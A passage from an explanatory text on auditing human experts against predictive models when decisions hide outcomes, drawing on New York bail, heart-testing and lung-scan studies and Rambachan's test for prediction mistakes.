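**The doctors must be about equally skilled at using private information.** The bottom row of the table combines the model with the lenient doctor, who chose the first 100 admissions. Suppose 30 of those 100 would have had an event at home, compared with only 20 of the 100 patients who most worried the strict doctor. If the strict doctor had chosen the first 100 as well as the lenient doctor did, and the next 100 no worse than before, the strict doctor's total would have been 30 events rather than 40. Nearly all of the model's apparent advantage would then have come from the lenient doctor's skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found such differences among bail judges.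 About 10% of the judges they studied outperformed an algorithm when they overrode it, and these judges were more likely than the others to use relevant private information.

The comparison needs enough cases because events are rare. If the two policies were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 29 and 40 events in groups of 1,000 roughly one time in six. With 10,000 patients per doctor and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

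The method also can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient expert's. If no doctor discharges more than 90% of patients, it can't show what would happen at 95%. And it uses only a fraction of the data, because it tests the model's ranking only on the lenient expert's cases.

### Bounds from quasi-random assignment

Researchers call the assignment of cases to experts quasi-random when it follows a schedule that works almost like a lottery. An auditor who has quasi-random assignment but doesn't want to assume that the experts are equally skilled can report a range instead of a single figure.

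The lenient doctor's records imply a range for the event rate. If none of the 100 admitted patients would have had an event at home, the rate for all 1,000 would be 54 in 1,000, or 5.4%. If all of them would have, it would be 154 in 1,000, or 15.4%. The strict doctor's records allow anything from 4% to 24%, so they don't narrow the range. This range is valid but wide, and it gets wider as the experts' decisions hide more outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines the assumptions needed to get an exact answer from several decision-makers with different rules, and describes those assumptions as "overly strong".

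One such assumption is that a trend across judges continues beyond the most lenient of them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the misconduct rate among the people this judge releases is close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from the most lenient judges in New York City. Suppose, with invented figures, that three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and that 12%, 14% and 16% of those released miss court. A straight line through these points gives 18% at full release.

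That answer depends on defendants whose outcomes nobody observed. For the average to reach 18%, the last tenth of defendants would have to miss court at a rate of 36%. If their true rate were 60%, the average would be 20.4%. Arnold and colleagues got the same main result under different extrapolations, which is reassuring, though every extrapolation still goes beyond the data. They estimated that 4.2 percentage points of the 6.8-point gap between white and Black defendants' release rates came from judges treating people with the same potential for misconduct differently. The rest reflected differences in risk, which a simple comparison of release rates would have missed. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later used the same judges to correct an algorithm's predictions for missing outcomes, which made the predictions more accurate.

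A randomized trial can narrow the range without any assumption about a trend. D'Amour explains how, using a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for comparing people with algorithms. Take a lender again, and count a loan that ends in default as an error of cost 1 and the refusal of a good borrower as an error of cost *ℓ*. For an applicant whom the officer refused and the model would accept, there are two possibilities. If the applicant would have defaulted, the model made an error of cost 1 and the officer made none. If the applicant would have repaid, the officer made an error of cost *ℓ* and the model made none. Each such applicant can therefore swing the comparison by 1 + *ℓ*, so

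width of the range = (1 + *ℓ*) × (share of applicants whom the officer refused and the model would accept).

Now suppose the trial assigns applicants at random to cautious or permissive officers, and the model would accept 700 of every 1,000. Among those 700, cautious officers approve 500, of whom 480 repay and 20 default. Permissive officers approve 520, of whom 450 repay and 70 default. The permissive officers' records alone leave 180 outcomes unknown. Because assignment is random, the two groups of applicants are alike, so at least 480 of the 700 would repay (the cautious officers' figure) and at least 70 would default (the permissive officers' figure). Combining the records therefore leaves 150 outcomes unknown, a modest gain that requires no new data. D'Amour notes that this improves on the older practice of comparing the model with the most lenient decision-maker alone.

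### Limiting how much riskier the hidden cases can be

Most auditors have neither a randomized trial nor a rota that assigns cases to experts regardless of the details of the case, but they can still ask how much the cases with hidden outcomes would need to differ from the observed ones to overturn a finding.

In a hypothetical audit, a model gives 100 jailed defendants a 10% risk of missing court, and 10% of released defendants with the same predicted risk did miss it. The same judges released another 100 defendants, 30 of whom missed court. Jailing this second group and releasing the first would avoid 30 missed court dates and add about 10, if the jailed defendants were no riskier than their files suggest. If they were twice as risky, the swap would add about 20. If they were three times as risky, it would add as many missed dates as it avoided, so the auditor reports three as the break-even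 point.

The calculation is simple, but choosing a believable limit is hard because the records don't show how much the judge learned in the courtroom. One way to get evidence is to give the model some information that the experts had and it lacked, then see how far its predictions move, as the heart-testing study did with electrocardiograms. Another is to use an outside estimate of the overall rate. If earlier surveys show that 8% of patients like the doctors' have a serious event when sent home, then 80 of the lenient doctor's 1,000 patients would have had one if all of them had been sent home. The records show 54, which leaves 26 among the 100 admitted. This works only if the surveyed patients are comparable, and a small error in the overall rate causes a large error in the estimate for the admitted patients. If the true rate were 9%, the estimate would be 36 events instead of 26.

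An auditor who can't defend a particular limit on how much the hidden outcomes differ from the observed ones should publish the break-even point, meaning the difference at which the audit's conclusion would no longer hold. Readers who know the court or hospital can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

### Using a substitute outcome that everyone has

Sometimes an expert's decision hides one outcome but leaves a related one visible. In the heart study, untested patients had no test results, but their later heart attacks and deaths were still visible. Bail has no equally good substitute, because a jailed defendant can't miss court or commit a crime outside jail. An auditor could follow jailed defendants after their cases end, but by then jail may have changed their risk, for example by making them lose a job or a home.

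Substitute outcomes also bring back proxy error. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child-abuse hotline whose call workers decide which reports to investigate. The hotline's models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. Many children at risk need some other kind of help and never leave home. An investigator's visit may also reduce the danger, in which case a correct decision to investigate looks like a false alarm. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals did not. An auditor who relied on removals would have counted those decisions as mistakes.

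De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training the model on call workers' decisions where the workers appear to agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. Only one worker handled each call, so they inferred agreement by checking whether a prediction of the decision depended on many workers' past choices or only a few. The resulting model may well be a better tool for call workers, but like any model trained on past decisions, it is poorly suited to an audit. Experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, as the researchers acknowledge.

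The same objection applies to asking specialists what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this to predict neurological recovery, because the usual corrections are hard to justify when doctors act on forecasts of recovery and on things they notice at the bedside. For many of these patients, there may be no better evidence than the specialists' answers.

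### The New York bail study

The best-known application of these methods is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It covers the 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013 for whom a judge had to make a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court.

The model predicted failure to appear, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. It used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race or ethnicity. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 203,338 cases until they had finalized their analysis, then tested the model on them.

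The most direct finding in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" doesn't depend on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked riskiest, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. The law told judges to consider the risk of failing to appear, and whatever they saw in these defendants didn't make them safe to release by that standard.

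Court schedules assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Kleinberg and colleagues next compared lenient judges with strict ones who worked in the same borough, in the same month and on the same day of the week. They sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the model had chosen the extra defendants to jail from among those whom the most lenient judges released, the same increase would have cut failures by 20.1%. The strictest fifth jailed 22.3 points more than the most lenient fifth and had 30.7% fewer failures, while the model would have cut failures by 49.8% with the same increase. These figures depend on judges being about equally good at using private information.

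The best-known figures come from a different exercise, in which the model re-ranked all the defendants and decided whom to jail. It could reduce crime by 24.7% without changing the number in jail, or reduce the number in jail by 41.9% without changing crime. "Crime" here means failure to appear, which fell from about 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants in the first case. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a practitioners' digest of the 2017 working paper, reports a fall of 11.1% for other crimes.

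The 24.7% and 41.9% from the re-ranking are less secure than the figures from the comparison of judges because they need a stronger assumption. The re-ranking releases people whom judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants whom judges released. This step went wrong in the example of the relatives in the courtroom. The comparison of judges makes it more believable that the model ranks released defendants well, but it can't show how the jailed ones would have behaved.

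Black and Hispanic defendants made up 82.0% of all defendants, 88.9% of those judges jailed and 90.1% of those the unconstrained model would have jailed. When Kleinberg and colleagues required the model to jail the same racial shares as the judges, simulated crime still fell by 24.6%, almost as much as without the constraint. With equal release rates for all groups, it fell by 23.0%. So the simulated gains did not depend on jailing more minority defendants. These shares describe only who goes to jail, not whether the arrests and criminal records the model uses are fair.

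Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model on the judges' decisions instead of on outcomes, to estimate how likely judges were to jail a person with a given file. A simulated policy that jailed the people with the highest estimates did better than the judges, although not as well as the model trained on outcomes. The second model could improve on the judges because it captured only their usual response to each kind of file and left out whatever made a judge depart from it, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's mood. If those departures had mostly reflected useful private information, removing them would have made the decisions worse. On average they seem to have added more error than useful information, though a few judges could still have used private information well.

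All of these results come from simulating a policy. No judge in the study saw the model's output, and no court jailed or released anyone because of it. The Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that the gains would appear only if judges believed the predictions and acted on them, and it recommends pilots first. A separate test is needed to tell whether judges were pursuing something other than court attendance, in which case some of their apparent mistakes would be differences in values.

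*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which judges received recommendations from a pretrial risk assessment in some cases but not in others. The recommendations didn't make the judges' decisions on cash bail any more accurate. Decisions made by the risk score alone, or by a large language model alone, were less accurate than the judges'. The trial used neither the New York model nor New York's judges, so it doesn't refute the simulations, but it does mean that a court can't assume a risk score will outperform its judges just because a different model did so in a simulation.

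## Finding risks that experts overlook or overrate

To find the risks that experts misjudge, an auditor groups held-out cases by the reference model's predicted risk. The auditor then picks out the cases in high-risk groups that experts treated as safe and those in low-risk groups that they treated as dangerous. Outcomes then determine whether the experts or the model misjudged the risk. If the patients whom doctors sent home despite a high predicted risk did well, the doctors were right and the auditor has found a fault in the model.

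Suppose a hospital's doctors see 500 patients in the model's highest-risk group and 7,000 in its lowest. They discharge 250 of the 500, and 45 of those (18%) have a serious event at home within a month. They admit 700 of the 7,000, and 14 of those (2%) need hospital care. If the doctors had instead admitted the 250 high-risk patients they discharged and sent home 250 of the 700 low-risk patients they admitted, total admissions would have been the same. The hospital would have admitted 45 more patients who were about to have a serious event, and sent home about 5 who needed hospital care.

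Nobody had to guess what would happen to the 250 high-risk patients at home, because that is where they were. Whatever the doctors noticed about them is already reflected in the 18%. The case for the swap still rests on some assumptions:

- Hospital care has to help. If all 5 low-risk patients would come to harm at home, the swap does some good only if admission would have helped more than 5 of the 45, or one in nine.
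- The 14 have to include everyone who benefited from being admitted. A patient who received fluids and went home well may have avoided an event because of the stay. The swap breaks even if 18% of the low-risk admissions were necessary, which is nine times the recorded share.
- The 250 low-risk patients sent home have to be typical of the 700. If doctors chose the ones who worried them least, the number needing care would probably be below 5.
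- A bed has to be worth about the same to the hospital whoever is in it. The swap keeps the number of admissions constant, but sicker patients tend to stay longer.

Chance matters less here because, with 250 patients, the true rate behind an observed 18% is plausibly between 13% and 23%, far above 2%.

### Heart tests at one hospital

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart-testing study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022, applies this procedure to real decisions. It covers 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients between 2010 and 2015. The researchers excluded people aged 80 or over and those with illnesses such as advanced cancer or dementia, because they might not have benefited from invasive treatment.

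Doctors could test for a blockage in two ways. In a stress test, the patient exercises or takes a drug while staff monitor the heart. In a catheterization, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the coronary arteries and can place a stent during the same procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if a stent or bypass surgery followed within ten days of the visit. Doctors tested patients at 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests were positive.

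Tested and untested patients leave different evidence behind, so the check for error has two parts. Let *b*\* be the testing threshold. Let *Y* be the share of a group's tests that were positive. Let *A* be the share of the group's untested patients who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest, or died, within thirty days. If tests are never wrong, doctors over-test the group when

*Y* < *b*\*

and under-test it when

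*A* > *μ* + *ζb*\*,

where *μ* is the rate of such events among people without a blockage, and *ζ* is the amount that an untreated blockage adds to it. Nobody knows *μ* and *ζ*, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer replaced the whole right-hand side with the 2% limit from clinical rules. They didn't assume that 2% is the correct limit, only that doctors accept it and wouldn't knowingly leave a group above it untested.

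To check for over-testing, they divided the tested patients in the held-out data into fifths by predicted risk. The last column of the table uses the same cutoffs for all held-out visits.

| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life gained | Visits at which doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
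| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The doctors tested riskier patients more often, but 62.4% of their tests failed to meet the usual American standard of at most $150,000 per year of life gained. As a group, these tests cost $265,114 per year of life. The calculation assumes that treatment removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage, a figure from randomized trials.

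Some of this waste came from doctors choosing the wrong test rather than misjudging patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) calculated the value of each kind of test separately in the appendix to their study. Stress tests weren't worth their cost in any risk group. Even in the highest-risk fifth, they cost $465,476 per year of life gained, compared with $40,253 for catheterization. An auditor who blamed every low-value test on a poor estimate of risk would have missed how often doctors chose the wrong test.

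### What a naive audit would have claimed

The table also shows that doctors left most of the highest-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show in their appendix how badly an audit can go wrong if it fills in the missing test results with the model's predictions. The model predicted 2,797 positive results among untested visits, and the doctors' tests had found 255, which would mean that the doctors missed 91.6% of all heart attacks in the emergency department. (The main text gives slightly different counts, 2,738 and 266.)

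Electrocardiograms can give doctors information about risk that a predictive model misses. Doctors had ordered one at 29.4% of visits, and they used the results sensibly. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with ST elevation, a classic warning sign, were 7.2 percentage points more likely to get further testing, and their tests were 24.7 percentage points more likely to be positive.

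The researchers then trained a neural network on the raw ECG tracings and the original risk prediction. The new prediction was lower for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients, about a quarter of whom dropped out of the highest-risk group. New information would normally raise some predictions and lower others, but nearly all of these fell because of how the original model was trained. It had learned from tested patients, whom doctors had selected partly for their worrying ECGs, and it assigned the same high risk to untested patients with similar records.

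However, besides the tracing, the new model also learned from untested patients' later heart trouble, and one of its inputs recorded whether the doctor had ordered a test. Those changes would probably have lowered the predictions for untested patients even if the tracings had been useless. The 97.5% is therefore good evidence that the original model overestimated risk for untested patients, but it doesn't measure how much the doctors learned from the ECG.

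### What happened to the untested patients

Among all untested patients, 1.1% had a heart attack or cardiac arrest or died within thirty days, which is below the 2% limit and so did not justify testing everyone. Mullainathan and Obermeyer then sorted the untested patients by predicted risk, using cutoffs that divide the tested patients into tenths. The rate was 15.6% in the highest group and 6.8% in the next. The four highest groups, which together held 6.9% of the untested patients, all had rates high enough to justify testing under current guidelines.

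These are probably undercounts. The researchers counted a heart attack diagnosis only if a blood test had found troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. They took data on deaths from Social Security records, which cover people who die outside the hospital. But if a patient was treated for a heart attack at the unaffiliated hospital two blocks away and survived, the researchers had no record of it.

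The high rates show that these patients were in danger, but doctors may have known this and judged them too frail for a stent. Their ages are some evidence against the idea that they were too frail. The untested patients whom the researchers flagged for testing were 58.5 years old on average, close to the average of 57.8 for tested patients, while patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment averaged 68.5.

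A better check is whether the patient had an ECG. A doctor who suspects a blockage will order one even for a patient who couldn't tolerate surgery, because it is cheap and harmless and helps in choosing drugs. If doctors had knowingly left frail patients untested, then high-risk patients without an ECG should have had few events. In the top quarter of predicted risk, 7.5% of untested patients had an event. The rate was 4.3% among those who also had no ECG, and 6.6% among those with no troponin test. The lower rate without an ECG suggests that doctors had recognized some of the danger. But 4.3% is still more than twice the limit, and doctors apparently never suspected heart trouble in these patients.

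### Comparing shifts that test more and less

This does not prove that testing the overlooked patients would have helped them. A randomized trial would be the best evidence, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences in testing between triage shifts as a partial substitute. Triage nurses see each patient first, and what they pass on can influence whether the doctor orders a test. Patients meet different nurses depending on when they arrive. For each patient, the researchers calculated how often doctors tested the other patients on the same shift. They used this rate to compare patients' health over the following year across 123,289 first visits, adjusting for predicted risk and the hour, weekday, week and year of arrival. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

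On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better. But among patients in the highest fifth of predicted risk, 7.7% of whom died within a year, the death rate was about 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of about a third.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and the true effect could be nearly twice as large or close to zero. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on the highest-testing shifts and 5.8% on the lowest (these rates come from a different sample and aren't comparable with the table). If the extra tests alone explain the result, 26.5 more tests per 100 patients prevented 2.6 deaths, or about one death for every ten tests. That would be an extraordinarily large effect in a group where fewer than one in ten died.

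The extra tests may have gone to patients in unusual danger. A triage team that is quick to suspect heart trouble may also get patients monitored and medicated sooner, in which case the tests would explain only part of the benefit. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that generally better care would also have helped low-risk patients, who did not benefit. This rules out shifts that gave better care overall, but not shifts that were better with heart patients in particular.

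Cutting the number of tests also wouldn't have solved the problem. On the lowest-testing shifts, doctors tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients instead of 3.0%, a cut of 87%. They cut tests of the highest-risk patients by almost as much, 82%. Paying doctors to test as little as they did on those shifts would have removed valuable tests along with wasteful ones.

### How many patients should doctors have tested?

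The August 2021 draft of the study and the later text both put the over-tested group at 62% of current tests, but they differ on the size of the under-tested group. In the draft, Mullainathan and Obermeyer put it at 61% of the number of patients tested. The later text gives a range from 15.6% to 99.5%, with different assumptions behind each end.

The 15.6% figure covers only the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the one group in which deaths fell significantly. It is the increase in tests if doctors had tested these patients at the rate of the highest-testing shifts (32.3%) instead of the average rate (18.1%). The 99.5% figure includes every group in which testing looks worth its cost, and it assumes that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk. The ECG check gives good reason to doubt that assumption, so 15.6% is the safer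 figure to quote.

Baicker and Obermeyer also use the lower figure in *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*. By their account, the best policy would drop 62.4% of current tests and add 15.6%, for 46.8% fewer tests overall. The average cost would fall from $89,714 to $59,390 per year of life. They don't recommend testing every high-risk patient, because no shift came close to doing that, so the results are unknown. Some patients go untested for good reasons that are missing from the data, such as a bruise that explains the chest pain. In 2022 they were running a randomized trial of the algorithm.

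Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the main analysis on 4,425,247 emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance program for older and disabled people. They classed 52.6% of tests as wasteful and estimated that doctors should have added at least 17.9% more tests for high-risk patients. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to one hospital, but the Medicare evidence for under-testing is weaker. Insurance claims contain no ECGs or laboratory results, so the researchers couldn't confirm diagnoses or exclude patients whom doctors had suspected of heart trouble. Without arrival times, they also couldn't compare shifts.

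### Finding the cause

Once outcomes show that doctors misjudge some groups of patients, an auditor can look for the reason by comparing what predicts the doctors' choices with what predicts the outcomes. Doctors overrate a fact if it strongly affects whom they test but has little to do with the test results, and they overlook a fact if it predicts the results but hardly affects whom they test.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer first asked how many facts doctors seemed to use. They built a series of formulas to predict test results, each with a different number of inputs, and checked them on held-out visits. The formula that best predicted test results used 224 inputs, while the one that best matched the doctors' decisions used only 49. The extra risk information in the larger formula helped predict which tests would be positive but had almost no relation to whom doctors tested. The doctors gave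 most of the 49 facts roughly the right weight. They seem to have gone wrong mainly by ignoring many other facts that each matter a little.

This fits the pattern of errors. Of the high-risk patients whom doctors left untested, 74.2% came from the 20% of patients whose risk the 49-input formula understated most. Some of that is a selection effect, because patients were included in this comparison for scoring high on the full model, and a simpler formula will tend to score such patients lower. An auditor can also learn only so much about any one doctor from the number of inputs, because the formula describes the choices of many doctors at once and will miss a fact that only one or two of them use well.

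Chest pain was the clearest example of a symptom that doctors overweighted. Patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. To see whether this was part of a wider pattern, the researchers made a second risk prediction from symptoms alone. It helped predict who would be tested, even among patients with the same overall risk, but not the test results. Doctors were therefore giving symptoms too much weight. They gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

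The effect was strongest for nine symptoms that fit the usual picture of a heart attack because they are more common in patients with a blockage than in others. Patients in the top fifth for risk based on these symptoms were 16.2 points more likely to be tested than their overall risk justified. That is as large as the effect of moving from the 50th to the 98th percentile of the risk ranking.

Experience may improve doctors' testing decisions. For each additional year since residency, doctors tested 0.58 points more of the highest-risk patients and slightly fewer of the lowest-risk ones. But the researchers couldn't tell whether doctors learn with time or whether the less accurate ones leave. They present all of these findings about causes as suggestive, and an auditor should treat them as things to check with the doctors.

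### Scans for blood clots in the lung

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) had earlier looked for the same two kinds of error in the use of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* covers 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009. Doctors scanned 3.8% of the patients and found a clot in 6.9% of those scanned.

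For example, doctors scanned 3.7% of patients with a history of prostate cancer, about the same rate as for other patients, but their scans were over 50% more likely to find a clot. Cancer is a recognized risk factor for clots, but doctors didn't seem to be acting on it.

A simple comparison like this could mislead if cancer patients differ from others in some other way, or see doctors who scan less. Abaluck and colleagues therefore built a model in which each doctor scans a patient whose risk, as the doctor perceives it, exceeds the doctor's own threshold *τ*. Let *x* be a recorded fact about the patient, *β* its true effect on risk, and *β*′ the effect that the doctor acts on. Then

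share of scans that find a clot = *τ* + (*β* − *β*′)*x* + *λ*,

where *λ* depends only on how likely the doctor was to scan a patient with that record. If doctors give the fact its correct weight, the middle term is zero. Two patients of the same doctor who were equally likely to be scanned should then be equally likely to have a clot. If the one with cancer is more likely to have one, doctors are giving cancer too little weight.

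The overlooked risks included several cancers, a past clot in the lung or leg, and a recent hospital stay. Doctors underestimated the risk of patients with a hospital stay in the past thirty days by about 11 percentage points. They responded to recent surgery, which popular risk scores include, but not enough to other kinds of hospital stay, which the scores mostly leave out. Black patients were less likely to be scanned than others despite a higher risk. Doctors overrated the risk from atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), chronic lung disease and narrowed heart arteries, all of which can cause chest pain or breathlessness, the typical signs of a clot. This resembles the mistake doctors made about heart attacks, although claims data record past diagnoses, not the symptoms the patient arrived with.

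Abaluck and colleagues estimated that 84% of doctors scanned too many patients. That figure depends heavily on how often a scan shows a clot that isn't there. They assumed a false-positive rate of 4%, from the only study they knew of, so a scan was worthwhile if the patient's risk of a clot was at least 6.2%. At a false-positive rate of 3% the threshold would be 5.0%, and with no false positives it would be 1.5%. In their simulations, ending over-scanning would raise the net benefit of the scans by 60%, while giving each risk factor its correct weight would raise it by more than 300%, mostly by finding clots that doctors currently miss.

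The evidence for overrated risks is stronger than the evidence for overlooked ones. Doctors scan many patients with chronic lung disease and find few clots, and those results are on record. The claim that doctors should scan more cancer patients concerns people nobody scanned, so it depends on assuming that what doctors can see but the data omit is distributed the same way whatever the patient's recorded conditions. Abaluck and colleagues explain that this assumption could fail if, for example, patients with prostate cancer come to the emergency department with breathlessness less often than others. Doctors may then already be scanning every one of them who needs it. The main results changed little when the researchers altered the list of recorded risk factors or let the unseen information vary from doctor to doctor, but neither check addresses unseen differences between patients with and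 without cancer. An auditor could test the claim more directly by tracking how many unscanned cancer patients soon died or returned with a clot, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did for heart attacks.

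## Telling a mistake from a difference in values

A high event rate among cases that an expert treated as safe shows that the cases were risky, but not that the expert misjudged the risk. The heart-testing study could address this with its check on ECG orders. The problem is harder in court, where a judge may have aims that the reference model leaves out. A judge who releases a 19-year-old with a record of missed hearings may have underestimated the risk, or may have estimated it correctly and decided that jail would do a teenager too much harm.

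Virginia's courts provide some evidence that judges do this. In the early 2000s they introduced a risk score for sentencing nonviolent felony offenders, with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges were often lenient to young defendants with high scores. The score's introduction raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation.

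The judges had the scores, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they see young people as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suggested that earlier studies, including the New York bail study, may have overestimated how often judges mispredict. But the judges could also have disbelieved the scores. The abstract of the 2024 published version says only that the departures were "suggestive of alternative objectives".

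### How a missing aim makes a sound decision look wrong

Suppose a judge counts each missed court date as a cost of 3. Jailing someone who would have come back costs *d*, which is 1 for a defendant over 25 and 3 for a younger one, who might lose a first job or a place at school. If the risk of a missed date is *r*, releasing the defendant costs 3*r* on average and jailing the defendant costs (1 − *r*)*d*. The judge should detain when

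*r* > *d* / (3 + *d*),

which gives a threshold of 25% for older defendants and 50% for younger ones.

This judge predicts every risk correctly, releasing 100 young defendants with a 40% risk and jailing 100 older ones with a 30% risk. Swapping the two groups would cut missed court dates from 40 to 30 without jailing more people, so an auditor looking only at missed dates would call the judge's decisions a mistake. By the judge's own values, though, the swap would increase total harm from 190 (40 missed dates weighted at 3 each and 70 needless detentions of older defendants at 1 each) to 270 (30 missed dates at 3 each and 60 needless detentions of young defendants at 3 each).

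The missing aim can also be a different outcome. Developers typically build pretrial risk tools to predict missed court dates, any new arrest or a violent arrest, but not an arrest for domestic violence (Janda, Bechtel and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Relationship of Domestic Violence Charges on Release and Detention Decision-Making*). Janda and colleagues describe the safety of survivors and children as a paramount concern in domestic violence cases. If a judge detains a man for threatening his partner, and he has never missed a court date, an audit of missed court dates will make the judge look too strict.

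The law determines whether a judge may pursue such an aim. Gutenplan writes in *A Fairer, Safer, and More Just System for All New Yorkers* that New York's bail laws, unlike those of other reforming jurisdictions, do not let judges consider public safety. A New York judge who detained the man to protect his partner might have predicted the danger correctly but exceeded their legal authority.

### When decisions can reveal a mistake

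*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) works out when an auditor can tell a prediction mistake from an unusual set of aims, and proves that the decisions and recorded outcomes aren't enough without further assumptions. If every fact in the file may affect how much the judge minds each kind of error, each kind of defendant can have a separate threshold, and some set of thresholds will fit almost any pattern of decisions. The auditor also needs to assume some limit on how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Otherwise, the judge might have had perfect private information and jailed only those people.

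The auditor therefore needs a list of the characteristics that may affect the judge's aims, assuming that everything else affects only the judge's prediction. The auditor also needs an upper bound on how often the jailed defendants would have missed court if released, and can get this from the records of more lenient judges who saw similar defendants.

### Rambachan's test, step by step

The test relies on a property of averages. Suppose a judge accurately estimates each defendant's risk from everything available, including what happens in the courtroom, and jails anyone whose risk is above a threshold *t*. Everyone the judge releases has a risk of at most *t*, so the average risk of any group of released defendants is at most *t*. Likewise, the average risk of any group of jailed defendants is at least *t*.

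1. Divide the defendants by the characteristics that may affect the judge's aims, such as age. Rambachan also divides them by race. No judge should care about race, but a prejudiced judge can still predict accurately, and the test looks only for prediction mistakes.
2. Within each group, use a model to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. Rambachan trained the model on defendants whom other judges had released. Bands are necessary because even a crude yes-or-no coding of the New York files gives 134,062 kinds of defendant, with about four cases of each.
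3. For each band, calculate how often the defendants whom this judge released missed court.
4. For each band, calculate the highest rate at which the defendants whom this judge jailed could have missed court.
5. Within each group, compare the highest rate from step 3 with the lowest ceiling from step 4. An accurate judge with a single threshold must satisfy

highest rate among released defendants ≤ *t* ≤ lowest ceiling among jailed defendants.

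Suppose that, among defendants over 25, those the judge released from the top risk band missed court 45% of the time. In the lowest band, lenient judges released 960 of every 1,000 defendants, and 40 of those missed court. If all 40 jailed defendants would also have missed court, the total would be 80, which is the maximum. The judge under audit released 800 of a similar 1,000, and 30 missed court, so at most 50 of the 200 jailed defendants, or 25%, would have done so. No single threshold can explain the judge's decisions, because it would have to be at least 45% to fit the releases in the top band and at most 25% to fit the jailings in the lowest. With real data, the gap must also be too large to be explained by chance.

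Private information can't explain this, because the 45% is the observed rate among released defendants and the 25% ceiling already allows for the worst case among those jailed.

The result of an audit can depend on how the auditor groups defendants. Suppose the judge who is lenient to the young releases young defendants with a 40% risk and jails those with a 60% risk, but releases older defendants with a 20% risk and jails those with a 30% risk. If the auditor ignores age, the judge fails the audit, because the released young defendants are riskier than the jailed older ones. If the auditor checks each age group separately, the judge passes, because a threshold between 40% and 60% fits the decisions about young defendants and one between 20% and 30% fits the decisions about older ones.

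A judge who predicts badly can still pass the test. A judge who thinks every risk is twice its true size, and jails anyone they put above 50%, makes the same decisions as an accurate judge who jails anyone above 25%. The test detects only judges who rank defendants' risk wrongly, and only when the ceilings are low enough to expose the error.

### What failing the test means

A judge who fails the test has either mispredicted or pursued an aim that depends on something outside the auditor's list. One example in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) is family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in the courtroom but which are missing from the data.

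Suppose a defendant is the only carer of two small children. Childcare makes the parent more likely to miss a hearing, but it also makes the judge more reluctant to jail them. The judge may knowingly release this parent at a 45% risk, and a few hundred such cases could make an accurate judge fail the test. The problem arises because the same fact raises both the risk and the judge's reluctance. If having children made a parent more likely to attend, the low risk and the judge's sympathy would both favor release, and the released parents wouldn't push up the rate of missed hearings.

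Rambachan offers three ways to justify the list: following earlier research, using legal or social rules about what ought to matter, and trying several lists and reporting how the results change. The legal route has an advantage if the assumption is false. A judge who fails the test has then either mispredicted or acted on something the law says shouldn't count, and a court would want to know about both. The auditor still can't call the failure a prediction mistake without further evidence.

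### The 25 busiest judges in New York

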